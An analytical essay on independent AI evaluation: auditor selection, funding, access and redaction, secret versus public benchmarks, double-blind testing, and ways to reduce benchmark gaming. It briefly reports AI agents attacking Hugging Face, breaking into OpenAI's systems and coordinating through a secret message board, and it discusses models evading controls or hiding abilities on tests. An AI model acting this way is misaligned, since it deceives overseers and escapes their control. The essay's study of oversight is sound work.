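Anthropic has chosen METR as one of its embedded evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives METR the right to publish its results. The consulting firm Accenture is another. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

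Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which may give it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the lab and ban any payment that depends on the findings. But labs could still choose and pay their evaluators. A lab could therefore meet these conditions and still drop a strict evaluator when the contract ends, unless the letter's proposed protection against retaliation proves effective.

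Taxpayers fund government institutes, but the institutes may still depend on the labs for access. The US institute, CAISI, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

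### What a lab lets an auditor see

Many outside evaluators get too little time, information and access to the model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for labs to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. More access would help, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful. An auditor working inside the lab can still miss a problem if the lab decides which questions to ask or which records to hand over.

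METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows both the value of access and its limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 records of what individual agents did and thought. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 records. METR believes it eventually saw the vast majority of the relevant activity.

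OpenAI chose the period to investigate and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigators did not examine earlier misbehaviour in training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the quality of its safeguards, and they could not run the main model involved. They relied heavily on AI models to read the records. One of these was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of which had used the agents' secret message board. The report describes the agents' behaviour in detail, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. US air-crash investigators, unlike those OpenAI worked with, set the scope of their own investigations.

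An auditor that doesn't need a lab's money may still depend on the lab for future access. METR took no fee for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It discloses that it needs good relations with labs, and that it knew its report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in after an incident. METR says these concerns influenced some of its decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

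In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November. He considers the assessors good choices but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What an auditor may publish

METR has published conclusions that a lab would not have chosen. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion.

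Anthropic's next report, in August, also covered this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An auditor who sees private documents can also tell readers when a public claim is too confident. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers who saw only the public version could not have known how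 close the estimate was to two.

But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

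Redactions are not always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants redactions to be temporary and to protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic could probably defend many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property. A time limit would still help, because outsiders could eventually compare the evidence with the verdict.

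### Who checks the auditor

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who may publish | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old terms | the plant | the plant | the plant, on dates set in advance | the auditor reports to the plant and regulator | the regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, new terms | a random draw | a central pool | the same | the same | engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
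| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free computing from labs | private reports and other internal data | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | no regular repeat checks |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with $400,000 of OpenAI credit | records that OpenAI supplied | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | no regular repeat checks |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | no settled system | access like an employee's | no reporting standard yet | no system announced |
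| Government institutes | the government, with the lab's agreement | taxpayers | what the lab agrees to provide | the institute | the government |

None of the AI arrangements has an equivalent of Gujarat's repeat checks. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, saw the full text, and commented on the company's redactions. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

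AI audits are also harder to check, because an engineer can measure a plant's waste water again ten days later, but no instrument can confirm that a model is "low risk". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that labs don't yet make structured safety claims that outsiders could clearly verify or disprove. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, but writes in a personal capacity.

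Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around such claims. Suppose a lab claims that its monitoring catches 95 per cent of a model's attempts to get around its controls, and an auditor confirms this. A second team could then stage another 100 attempts of the same kind. If the monitoring catches only 80, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance, and both the lab and the auditor would have to account for it.

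A regulator could also test auditors by giving them a model with a deliberately planted, hidden fault. An auditor who passes the faulty model was either careless or lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which a supervisor similarly makes a secret change and sees whether the inspector reports it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter contains a milder check, a request that labs embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would expose an unusually lenient evaluator if the others had seen the same evidence.

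### Two audits of one model

Suppose that, before any audit, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. An honest auditor with full access would pass 95 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, like the fairly good safety test described earlier.

In the first audit, the lab pays three auditors itself and publishes only a favourable report. Each auditor wants to be hired again, so it awards a pass in half the cases where the evidence warrants a fail. An unsafe model then has a 65 per cent chance of passing with any one auditor and a 96 per cent chance of passing with at least one of the three.

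The second audit has terms like those in Gujarat. A public body picks one auditor at random, pays a fixed fee from a central fund and publishes the verdict whatever it is. Another team repeats a random part of the work. Because of these terms, a lenient auditor risks being caught and wins no business by being lenient.

| | Lab's terms | Gujarat-style terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | the lab, from three auditors | a random draw |
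| Who pays | the lab | a central fund |
| What the auditor sees | everything relevant | everything relevant |
| What gets published | one favourable report | the verdict, pass or fail |
| Who checks the auditor | nobody | a second team |
| Chance that an unsafe model gets a published pass | 96% | 30% |
| Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass | 19% | 7% |

A pass on the lab's terms barely changes readers' estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, which started at 20 per cent. Fixing one problem helps only partly. If the three auditors are honest but the lab still publishes only a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe after a pass is 14 per cent. It is also 14 per cent if there is only one, lenient auditor whose verdict is always published.

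These figures assume the auditors' errors are independent. If all three auditors relied on the same incomplete records, the lab would gain less by asking more than one, but readers would also learn less from a second opinion.

Good terms can't make up for poor access. Suppose the lab in the second audit can choose which records to show, and this lets 80 per cent of unsafe models pass. A model that passes then still has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe, even though the auditor is honest and a second team has checked the work using the same records.

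## Keeping test content secret, fresh or random

An evaluator who can't watch what labs do can still change the test so that labs gain less by preparing for it. In a private test, the evaluator withholds the questions from the labs being tested, so they can't train on those questions and have to guess what to train for. If secrecy made every point of inflation take four times as much effort in the earlier example where labs gamed by different amounts, average inflation would fall from 6.1 points to 1.9, and a score would remove 78 per cent of the reader's uncertainty instead of 61.

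Secrecy helps only against preparation for particular questions. A lab can still enter many versions of a model and keep the best score, and a model can still detect that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

### When to announce what a test covers

The economist Edward Lazear asked in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover. He compared the choice to policing roads. If there are few police and nobody knows where they are, drivers will risk speeding everywhere, so it is better to announce the locations and at least slow the traffic there. If there are many police or the fines are high, it is better to keep the locations secret, because drivers will slow down everywhere.

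A lab faces a similar calculation if, say, 100 skills matter, a test covers 20 of them, and doing well on a tested skill is worth $1 million. If the list is secret, each skill has a 20 per cent chance of being on it, so improving that skill is worth $200,000 on average. A lab that can improve a skill for $150,000 will work on all 100. A lab that needs $300,000 per skill will work on none, although it would have worked on the 20 if the evaluator had announced them. Doubling the reward would raise the average value of improving a skill to $400,000, and this lab would then work on all 100 too.

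In Lazear's model all preparation is real learning, so secrecy affects only how widely people prepare. The risk that models memorise answers is a separate reason to hide the questions. But Lazear's result is a reason not to hide what a test covers if it covers very little or labs barely care about it. A regulator who wants labs to rule out a few specific dangers may do better to name the dangers and hide only the questions.

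An evaluator can also announce what it will measure without saying how much each part will count. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks, knows which is easier and is tempted to neglect the other. To counter this, the employer can keep the worker unsure which task will count more.

Suppose a lab can gain 10 points on accuracy, gain 9 on safety, or split its effort and gain 5 on accuracy and 4.5 on safety. If both scores count equally, the lab will put all its effort into accuracy, which raises its overall score by 5 points, compared with 4.75 for the split. Now suppose one of the two scores will count for 90 per cent of the total and the other for 10, with an equal chance of either getting the larger weight. Focusing on accuracy then raises the overall score by either 9 points or 1,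 while splitting the effort raises it by 4.95 or 4.55.

A risk-averse lab will choose the split. A lab that cares only about the average will still neglect safety, because working on accuracy alone gains 5 points on average, and a lab that badly needs a spectacular launch may welcome the gamble. Accordingly, Ederer and his colleagues find that a vague scheme can work better than the best fully announced one when the worker is risk-averse and knows more than the employer about which task is easier.

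### Rewarding abilities the evaluator can't test

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to users. A lab may know about other tasks, because large labs have their own private tests.

Suppose eight skills matter equally, the evaluator can test only four, and the lab has limited capacity to divide among all eight. As in the paper's simulation, the squares of the eight skill levels can't add up to more than a fixed total, here 10,000. The lab could then reach a level of 35 in all eight skills, or 50 in four and zero in the rest. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test of its four skills, a model specialised in those four scores 50 and the balanced model scores 35. The lab therefore builds the specialised model, even though its average over all eight skills is only 25.

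The lab in this example has improved its model on everything the test measures, without memorising anything, and users are still worse off. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can rule this out. Whatever tasks a test includes, it could omit a very important one on which a different model would do best. The lab has no reason to build that model, because the omitted task doesn't affect the score.

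They propose drawing a task at random, after the lab has chosen its model, from a collection the lab hasn't seen. The lab then does best by maximising its average score over all tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to come up. If the lab in the example thinks all eight skills are equally likely, it expects a score of 25 from the specialised model and 35 from the balanced one, so it builds the balanced one, and the evaluator has rewarded four skills it can't test.

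This works only because the lab overestimates the evaluator. If the lab knew the evaluator could test just four skills, it would specialise as before. A lab that works closely with an evaluator, or has taken its tests many times, may know how many skills it can test.

### How repetition gives a test away

Each round of testing tells labs more about what the evaluator tends to ask. Suppose that the evaluator shows k tasks per round (in this formula k is a number of tasks, and has nothing to do with the propensity to game) and that N tasks matter in all. After t rounds, the loss from misdirected effort is at most

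4B × kt / (kt + N)

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. With N = 1,000 and k = 50, the bound is at about 5 per cent of its maximum after one round and 50 per cent after twenty.

This is a loose upper bound, so the true loss may be much smaller. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the fraction passes a quarter, which happens in the seventh round.

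The bound also depends on what the lab believes at the start. Truong and colleagues assume a lab that expects the test to reflect what matters to users and changes its mind slowly. A more suspicious lab would learn faster. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that the evaluator can test only a particular four of the eight skills. If the first five tasks all come from those four, the lab can be 97 per cent sure that the evaluator is limited to them.

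The evaluator can slow the leak by showing fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. The table covers a case where 1,000 tasks matter and a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column compares two models whose true averages differ by 5 points, with a separate random sample of tasks for each model.

| Tasks shown per round | Bound after one round, as a share of its maximum | Bound after 20 rounds | Typical error in a score | Chance that the worse model scores higher |
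|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 6.3 points | 29% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 2.8 points | 11% |
| 200 | 17% | 80% | 1.4 points | 1% |

Giving both models the same tasks would remove much of this noise, but the evaluator would have to test the models at about the same time, before the tasks could leak.

Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to infer eight underlying skills, then simulated an evaluator who could test four of them. When the evaluator published the test, users' results stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks it contained. With a random test, users' results came close to the best possible if the lab knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to practise on. When the evaluator repeated the test for 200 rounds with the same coverage, the loss kept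 growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks in each round.

This simulation uses real questions but models the lab with equations, so it shows that the argument holds for a realistic mix of questions, but not how actual labs respond to secret tests. Chatbot Arena provides some real evidence of leakage. Its visitors keep typing new requests, which labs can't memorise in advance, but training on the site's data still roughly doubled the win rate of Singh and colleagues' model on similar requests.

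The evaluator can counter the leak by changing what the test covers, guided by incident reports, users' complaints and reviews of which languages or skills are missing. When the evaluator did this in the simulation, the loss rose at first and later shrank. The total loss over 200 rounds was about 90 times as large under the worst designs as under the best. The worst designs showed many tasks per round and rarely changed, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

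Their formula for the best number of tasks per round is only a rough guide. In two simulated cases it gave about 10 and 12 tasks, but the best numbers were 3 and 34. In the second case, though, a wide range of task numbers did almost as well as the best.

### The double-blind pilot

A test of a commercial model is hard to keep secret because the questions normally pass through the lab's computers. The lab could log them, and they could end up in later training data even if nobody intended it. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but labs rarely hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because anyone who has them can copy the model.

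In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither the company nor the evaluators had to reveal their secrets to each other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) name four partners in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*: AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model.

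AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute used its own secret prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

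*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the partners enforced this. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. The chips also sign a digital fingerprint of all the software running on the machine. Each party checks that this fingerprint matches the software it agreed to before sending its model or prompts over an encrypted connection.

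Each party must also approve the other's code before it runs. Either may black out secret parts of its own code if the system confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results to the recipients the parties agreed on, and shuts down. In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

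The paper mainly shows that the method works on a commercial model. It reports no safety scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is. Encryption should slow the computing by less than 5 per cent. Most of the difficulty lay in legal agreements and code reviews. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions. Larger models would need many connected machines, which the partners have not yet tried.

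The pilot's protection was weaker than the design allows. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code used proprietary functions it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running. Because Google owned the machines as well as the model, the evaluators had to place considerable trust in the company they were testing. An independent host would reduce their reliance on Google.

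The name "double-blind" is also disputable. In a double-blind medical trial, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the treatment, so the researchers' hopes can't bias their judgement. But AVERI's staff knew whose model they were judging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build similar protections into AI chips, uses a more accurate term for such tests, "mutually privacy-preserving".

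According to that proposal, secrecy matters especially for safety tests because a lab that knew the tasks could train a model to behave safely on those tasks alone, or to hide a dangerous ability on them. The pilot guards against this for individual prompts, but MLCommons publishes the kinds of danger that AILuminate covers, so any lab can still train for those. An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs proof that they belong to the model customers will use. Otherwise, a lab could submit a special version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

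### What secrecy costs

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could examine them. If a secret test had as many faulty questions, only its owner could find out, and the owner might choose not to check. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing retired questions and letting an independent reviewer read the current ones.

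Readers also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the owner of a secret benchmark may also sell access or advice to the companies it ranks. Sometimes the owner is a competitor. Google DeepMind keeps 859 examples secret in FACTS Grounding, its test of whether models stick to the documents they are given. The Decoder reported at the launch that Google's own Gemini led the ranking. Gemini's lead isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders can't rule cheating out, just as they couldn't check OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath.

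A secret test that leaks to a few labs can be less informative than one every lab has seen. Suppose one lab in ten gets the questions and gains 15 points, the others gain nothing, and readers can't tell which lab it was. By the earlier formula, a score then removes 69 per cent of the reader's uncertainty. If all ten labs had seen the questions and gained 15 points each, readers could have subtracted the gain, and a score would still have removed 80 per cent, provided no model had reached the top of the scale.

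Any test that samples from a larger pool is also noisy. MLCommons warns that AILuminate's results vary considerably, partly because the test uses a limited number of prompts from an endless range. Outsiders can work out how much a public test's result depends on a few odd questions, but they need the evaluator to publish the margin of error if the test is secret.

### Whether secret tests last longer

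A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too similarly for it to distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026) examined 60 benchmarks that labs had cited in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Private benchmarks saturated as fast as public ones. Expert-built benchmarks lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

This suggests that hiding a benchmark's questions may do little to make it last, and that leaked questions are not the main reason benchmarks stop being useful. If leaks were the main reason, private benchmarks would last longer than public ones.

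But a secret test can saturate without any gaming, because models improve. Suppose the leading models' true ability in a subject rises from 60 to 95 per cent in two years, and gaming adds three points to their scores on a public test. They then score 98 on the public test and 95 on a private one. Neither test can still distinguish between the models, but only the private scores are accurate. A study of saturation would not show this difference.

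Designers also didn't choose at random which benchmarks to keep private. They may be more likely to hide the questions in subjects where labs compete hardest, and tests in those subjects would saturate quickly anyway. To measure the effect of secrecy on gaming, researchers would have to compare the same models' scores on public and secret questions of equal difficulty, as the twin tests described earlier do.

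### Renewed tests and hybrids

An evaluator can also replace the questions regularly. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, so that models can't have seen them in training. This prevents memorisation without anyone having to keep the questions secret for long. But if the new questions are always of the same kind, labs can still specialise in that kind, as in *Strategic Evaluation*. To prevent this, the evaluator has to change what the test covers as well as its wording.

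Changing what a test suite covers is slow. HELM, a large public set of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year. Renewing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 70 in May and another scores 74 in June, the June questions may just have been easier. The evaluator can check by giving the May model the June questions, if it still has access to that model.

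Other tests publish their design but hide their questions. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend this combination and cite the SAT as a model. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test covers and how well scores predict college grades. Outsiders can therefore judge, without seeing the questions, whether the test measures something worthwhile.

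AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a lab that runs a model on its own computers can keep an exact copy of every question, while students forget most of what they read in an exam. The table compares the SAT with five AI tests.

| Test | Questions | What is public about the design | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | secret | detailed specifications and studies of its accuracy | the College Board |
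| NIST's face recognition tests | secret, often even after the test | methods, with few details of the tasks | a US government agency |
| SEAL | secret | broad subjects only | Scale AI, a company |
| AILuminate | half secret | the dangers covered and the grading standard | MLCommons |
| Chatbot Arena | new ones from visitors | the ranking method | the site's operator |
| HELM | public | detailed documentation | Stanford |

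Scale AI's SEAL requires the most trust, because outsiders can't check its questions or most of its design. NIST is better placed to keep test data secret because it doesn't compete with the companies it tests. Through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST now offers something similar for AI models in general, testing them on data that it keeps to itself. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a bad result can stay away.

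AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The practice prompts let every lab get used to the format, so a model is less likely to do badly just because the test is unfamiliar.

A hybrid of this kind can also show how much each lab has inflated its score, if the evaluator reports the public and secret parts separately. FACTS Grounding has 860 public examples and 859 secret ones, but combines them into one score. A lab that gained 10 points on the public part by memorising answers would raise its combined score by 5, and readers would not notice. If the evaluator published 85 for the public part and 75 for the secret part, readers could see the gap and rely on the 75. Like a twin test, this comparison would not detect gains from practising the type of question, which tune-before-test is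 meant to correct for.

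## Equalising preparation and giving scores less weight

In the models so far, labs inflate a score by βk, where β is the weight readers give the score and k is the labs' propensity to game. An evaluator can lower k through tune-before-test, which gives every model the same practice, so a lab gains little from having practised more than its rivals. Readers can lower β by reacting less to scores than the evidence seems to justify. Both methods can work even if everyone knows what is on the test.

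### A race for first place

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies labs that care only about their place on a leaderboard. Each lab knows how good every lab's model is, but the leaderboard's designer does not. The labs decide simultaneously how much to train for the benchmark. Each then pays for this training and receives a reward that depends on its rank.

Suppose two labs' models would score 72 and 70 without gaming, first place is worth 5 points of reputation, and gaming by g points costs g²/20 (k = 10). The weaker lab can take first place by gaming by just over two points, at a cost of about 0.2. The stronger lab then games a little to retake the lead, and the weaker one responds. This continues until the weaker lab's score reaches 80, when it stops gaming because going beyond ten points would cost more than first place is worth. The stronger lab then has no reason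 to keep gaming either, but once it stops, the weaker lab can again take first place by gaming by just over two points.

Chen and colleagues prove that the labs can't settle into a stable ranking whenever the reward for overtaking the lab directly above outweighs the effort required for any one of them. They also prove that if the labs do settle, the ranking is correct and nobody games. They first show that a stable ranking must follow quality. The lab with the worst model then comes last whether or not it games, so it doesn't game. The next lab up can beat it without gaming, so it doesn't game either, and the same reasoning applies to each lab above.

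The proof assumes that a better model scores higher after the same training, that each extra bit of training helps less than the last, and that catching up is not easier for a weaker model at higher scores. "Settling" means each lab picks one level of effort and sticks to it. Labs might instead vary their effort unpredictably, in which case the weaker model would sometimes win.

The result also depends on scores having no random noise. If each score in the example had noise with a standard deviation of 5, a little gaming would only slightly improve a lab's chance of coming first, and the two labs would settle at about 2.7 points of gaming each. An endless race is therefore most likely where scores are precise and close together. Chen and colleagues expect such a race on benchmarks where the leading models all do very well or all do badly.

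### Making it harder to overtake

Tune-before-test, which some papers call train-before-test, works because models that have all had plenty of practice gain little from more. In the example, the race would stop if equal training made gaming cost 25 times as much, because the two points the weaker lab needs would then cost it 5.

To estimate the size of the effect, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality and fitted a curve to its score during training. Without equal training, 18 extra steps (144 examples) could change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of equal training, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

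That is an increase of about 21,000 times, but the second number comes from fitted curves. Near the top of a curve, where scores barely rise, a small error in the fit can change that number enormously. The training might also be affordable. At eight examples a step, it would use about three million short problems, which is very little text for a lab that trains on trillions of words, although writing that many suitable problems could be expensive.

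How much common training an evaluator needs depends on the reward for a higher rank. For a reward worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps would be enough for the pair of models hardest to keep in order. The stronger model in that pair gains about three times as much from practice as the weaker one. If both gained equally, the same formula would give about 73 steps, which is still little training.

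These estimates cover one family of models and assume that labs know exactly how good their rivals are. A lab that is unsure may game just in case, or may decide not to because it wrongly thinks it is too far behind. Chen and colleagues list both this uncertainty and noisy scores as questions for later work.

### Whether the rankings improve

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after giving them equal training, separately for each benchmark. Two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time before the training and about 88 per cent of the time after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

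Benchmarks could agree with one another and all be wrong, for instance if training favoured models that are easy to train. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, which none of them could have seen. The correlation between this ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the models had equal training for both text prediction and the benchmarks. Among models that had not been through post-training, how well they predicted new text before this training had a correlation of 0.78 with their benchmark ranking after it. This makes it less likely that the training created the agreement.

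The agreement may still reflect how much computing went into each model rather than general ability. After equal training, one underlying factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent, and it closely followed the amount of computing. A buyer who already knows which model is larger may therefore learn less from the improved ranking than the correlations suggest.

All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Each benchmark also needed at least 1,000 training examples, which many newer tests lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that needs only one worked example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. This made the rankings on two maths benchmarks more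 consistent, and the results on a reasoning benchmark were more stable than with ordinary equal training.

### What equal training can't fix

Testing models after equal training can rank them differently from an ordinary test. Suppose one model scores 80 as sold and 85 after training, while another scores 70 and then 90. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work should choose the second, but a company that will use it as it is should choose the first. Zhang et al. (2026) acknowledge in the later published version of their paper that direct testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready for use.

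Labs seldom let outsiders train their closed models, so a lab might have to do the training itself. Outsiders would then have to trust that it had used only the agreed examples. The secure computers in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot might eventually solve this problem, but the partners used them only to run a small model.

Training every model for a safety test may change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. If the models practise refusing the kinds of dangerous request in the test, their scores will measure how well each one learned to refuse, but customers need to know how the version without that practice behaves. Having labs sell the trained versions wouldn't solve this, because a model may have learned to behave well only on requests that look like the test.

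Tests of dangerous abilities are a partial exception. If criminals could obtain a model and train it further, the evaluator wants to know what it could do after that training. Training the model before the test can reveal an ability that an ordinary test would miss. But the purpose is to find the most each model can do, so the evaluator should train each one as well as possible, even if that means preparing models differently.

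### Committing to a lower weight

A reader who can't change the test can still reduce the reward for gaming it. Frankel and Kartik advise readers to announce in advance that they will give a score less weight than it seems to deserve, and then to do so.

When labs' propensity to game had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the weight on scores settled at 0.61 and the variance of the reader's error was 38.6. If the reader commits to a weight of 0.54 instead, labs game by 5.4 points on average, down from 6.1, and differ less in how much they game. The table breaks down the reader's error by source.

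| Source of error (variance) | Weight of 0.61 | Weight of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying too close to the average lab | 14.9 | 21.2 |
| Luck | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Differences in how much labs game | 14.3 | 8.5 |
| Total | 38.6 | 37.0 |

The lower weight makes the reader too cautious about unusually good and bad labs, but reduces the other two errors by more. Frankel and Kartik show that some reduction always helps in their model. At 0.61 the reader is already using the scores as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm and brings an immediate benefit by reducing gaming.

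In this example the reader's error shrinks by only 4 per cent, but labs also spend almost a quarter less on gaming. Commitment helps more when weaker labs are more inclined to game. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and k, the best committed weight is 0.50 instead of 0.66, and the error falls from 55.9 to 50.0. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which commitment turns an almost worthless score into an almost perfect one.

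The advice to give scores less weight can be wrong for someone who values the ability to game them. A university may want students who are good at preparing for exams, because they will have to sit more of them. If this matters enough, the university should give the exam more weight. Similarly, a buyer might value a lab's skill at tuning models to a task if the buyer plans to hire the lab to do that.

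### Who could keep the commitment

A reader who promised to give scores a weight of 0.54 will want to break that promise once the scores are in. Labs gamed less because they believed the promise, so their scores are now more reliable and deserve a weight of 0.65. Switching to that weight could cut the error from 37.0 to 35.1. But labs that expect the switch will game more from the start, which brings the weight back to 0.61 and the error back to 38.6.

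A single reader among many gains nothing even if it keeps the promise. Suppose ten buyers matter equally to the labs and one of them lowers its weight to 0.54. The average weight hardly changes, so labs game almost as much as before. That buyer's error rises to 39.2, because it gives up useful information while the other nine get most of the benefit from the slight drop in gaming. Frankel and Kartik make the same comparison between a dominant search engine, whose ranking rules websites respond to, and a college that competes with many others for students.

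A regulator or a very large customer could more easily commit to giving scores less weight, by writing the weight into a published rule before any lab submits a model and requiring a formal procedure to change it. A purchasing rule might, for example, give benchmarks a fifth of the marks and a trial on the customer's own work the other four-fifths. Officials would still be tempted to make an exception for an outstanding score, and every exception would make the rule less believable.

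### Publishing only a combined score

Readers who see only a combined score can't go back on a promise about how to weigh the tests behind it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) studies an intermediary that sees all the results, combines them by a fixed rule and publishes one number. Its main example is a credit-scoring company, which combines facts about borrowers that are easy to manipulate with others that are harder to manipulate.

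Suppose an evaluator has two tests that measure the same quality. Labs can game the first, which has the same noise as before, with a standard deviation of 5, and the same spread of k. Nobody can game the second, but its noise has a standard deviation of 10.

| What the reader does | Weight on the gameable test | Weight on the other test | Variance of the reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees both scores and uses them freely | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
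| sees only the combined score | 0.45 | 0.30 | 24.5 |
| sees both scores but commits to fixed weights | 0.44 | 0.28 | 24.3 |

In the second row, the intermediary gives the gameable test less weight to discourage gaming. It gives the other test more weight than the evidence alone would justify, so that the combined score is still right on average. A reader who saw both results would want to change the weights to 0.52 and 0.24, but the reader sees only the combined score and can't work out the separate results from it. Ball proves that an intermediary can nearly always improve on full disclosure this way, and that a reader who can truly commit does at least as well as one who relies on the intermediary.

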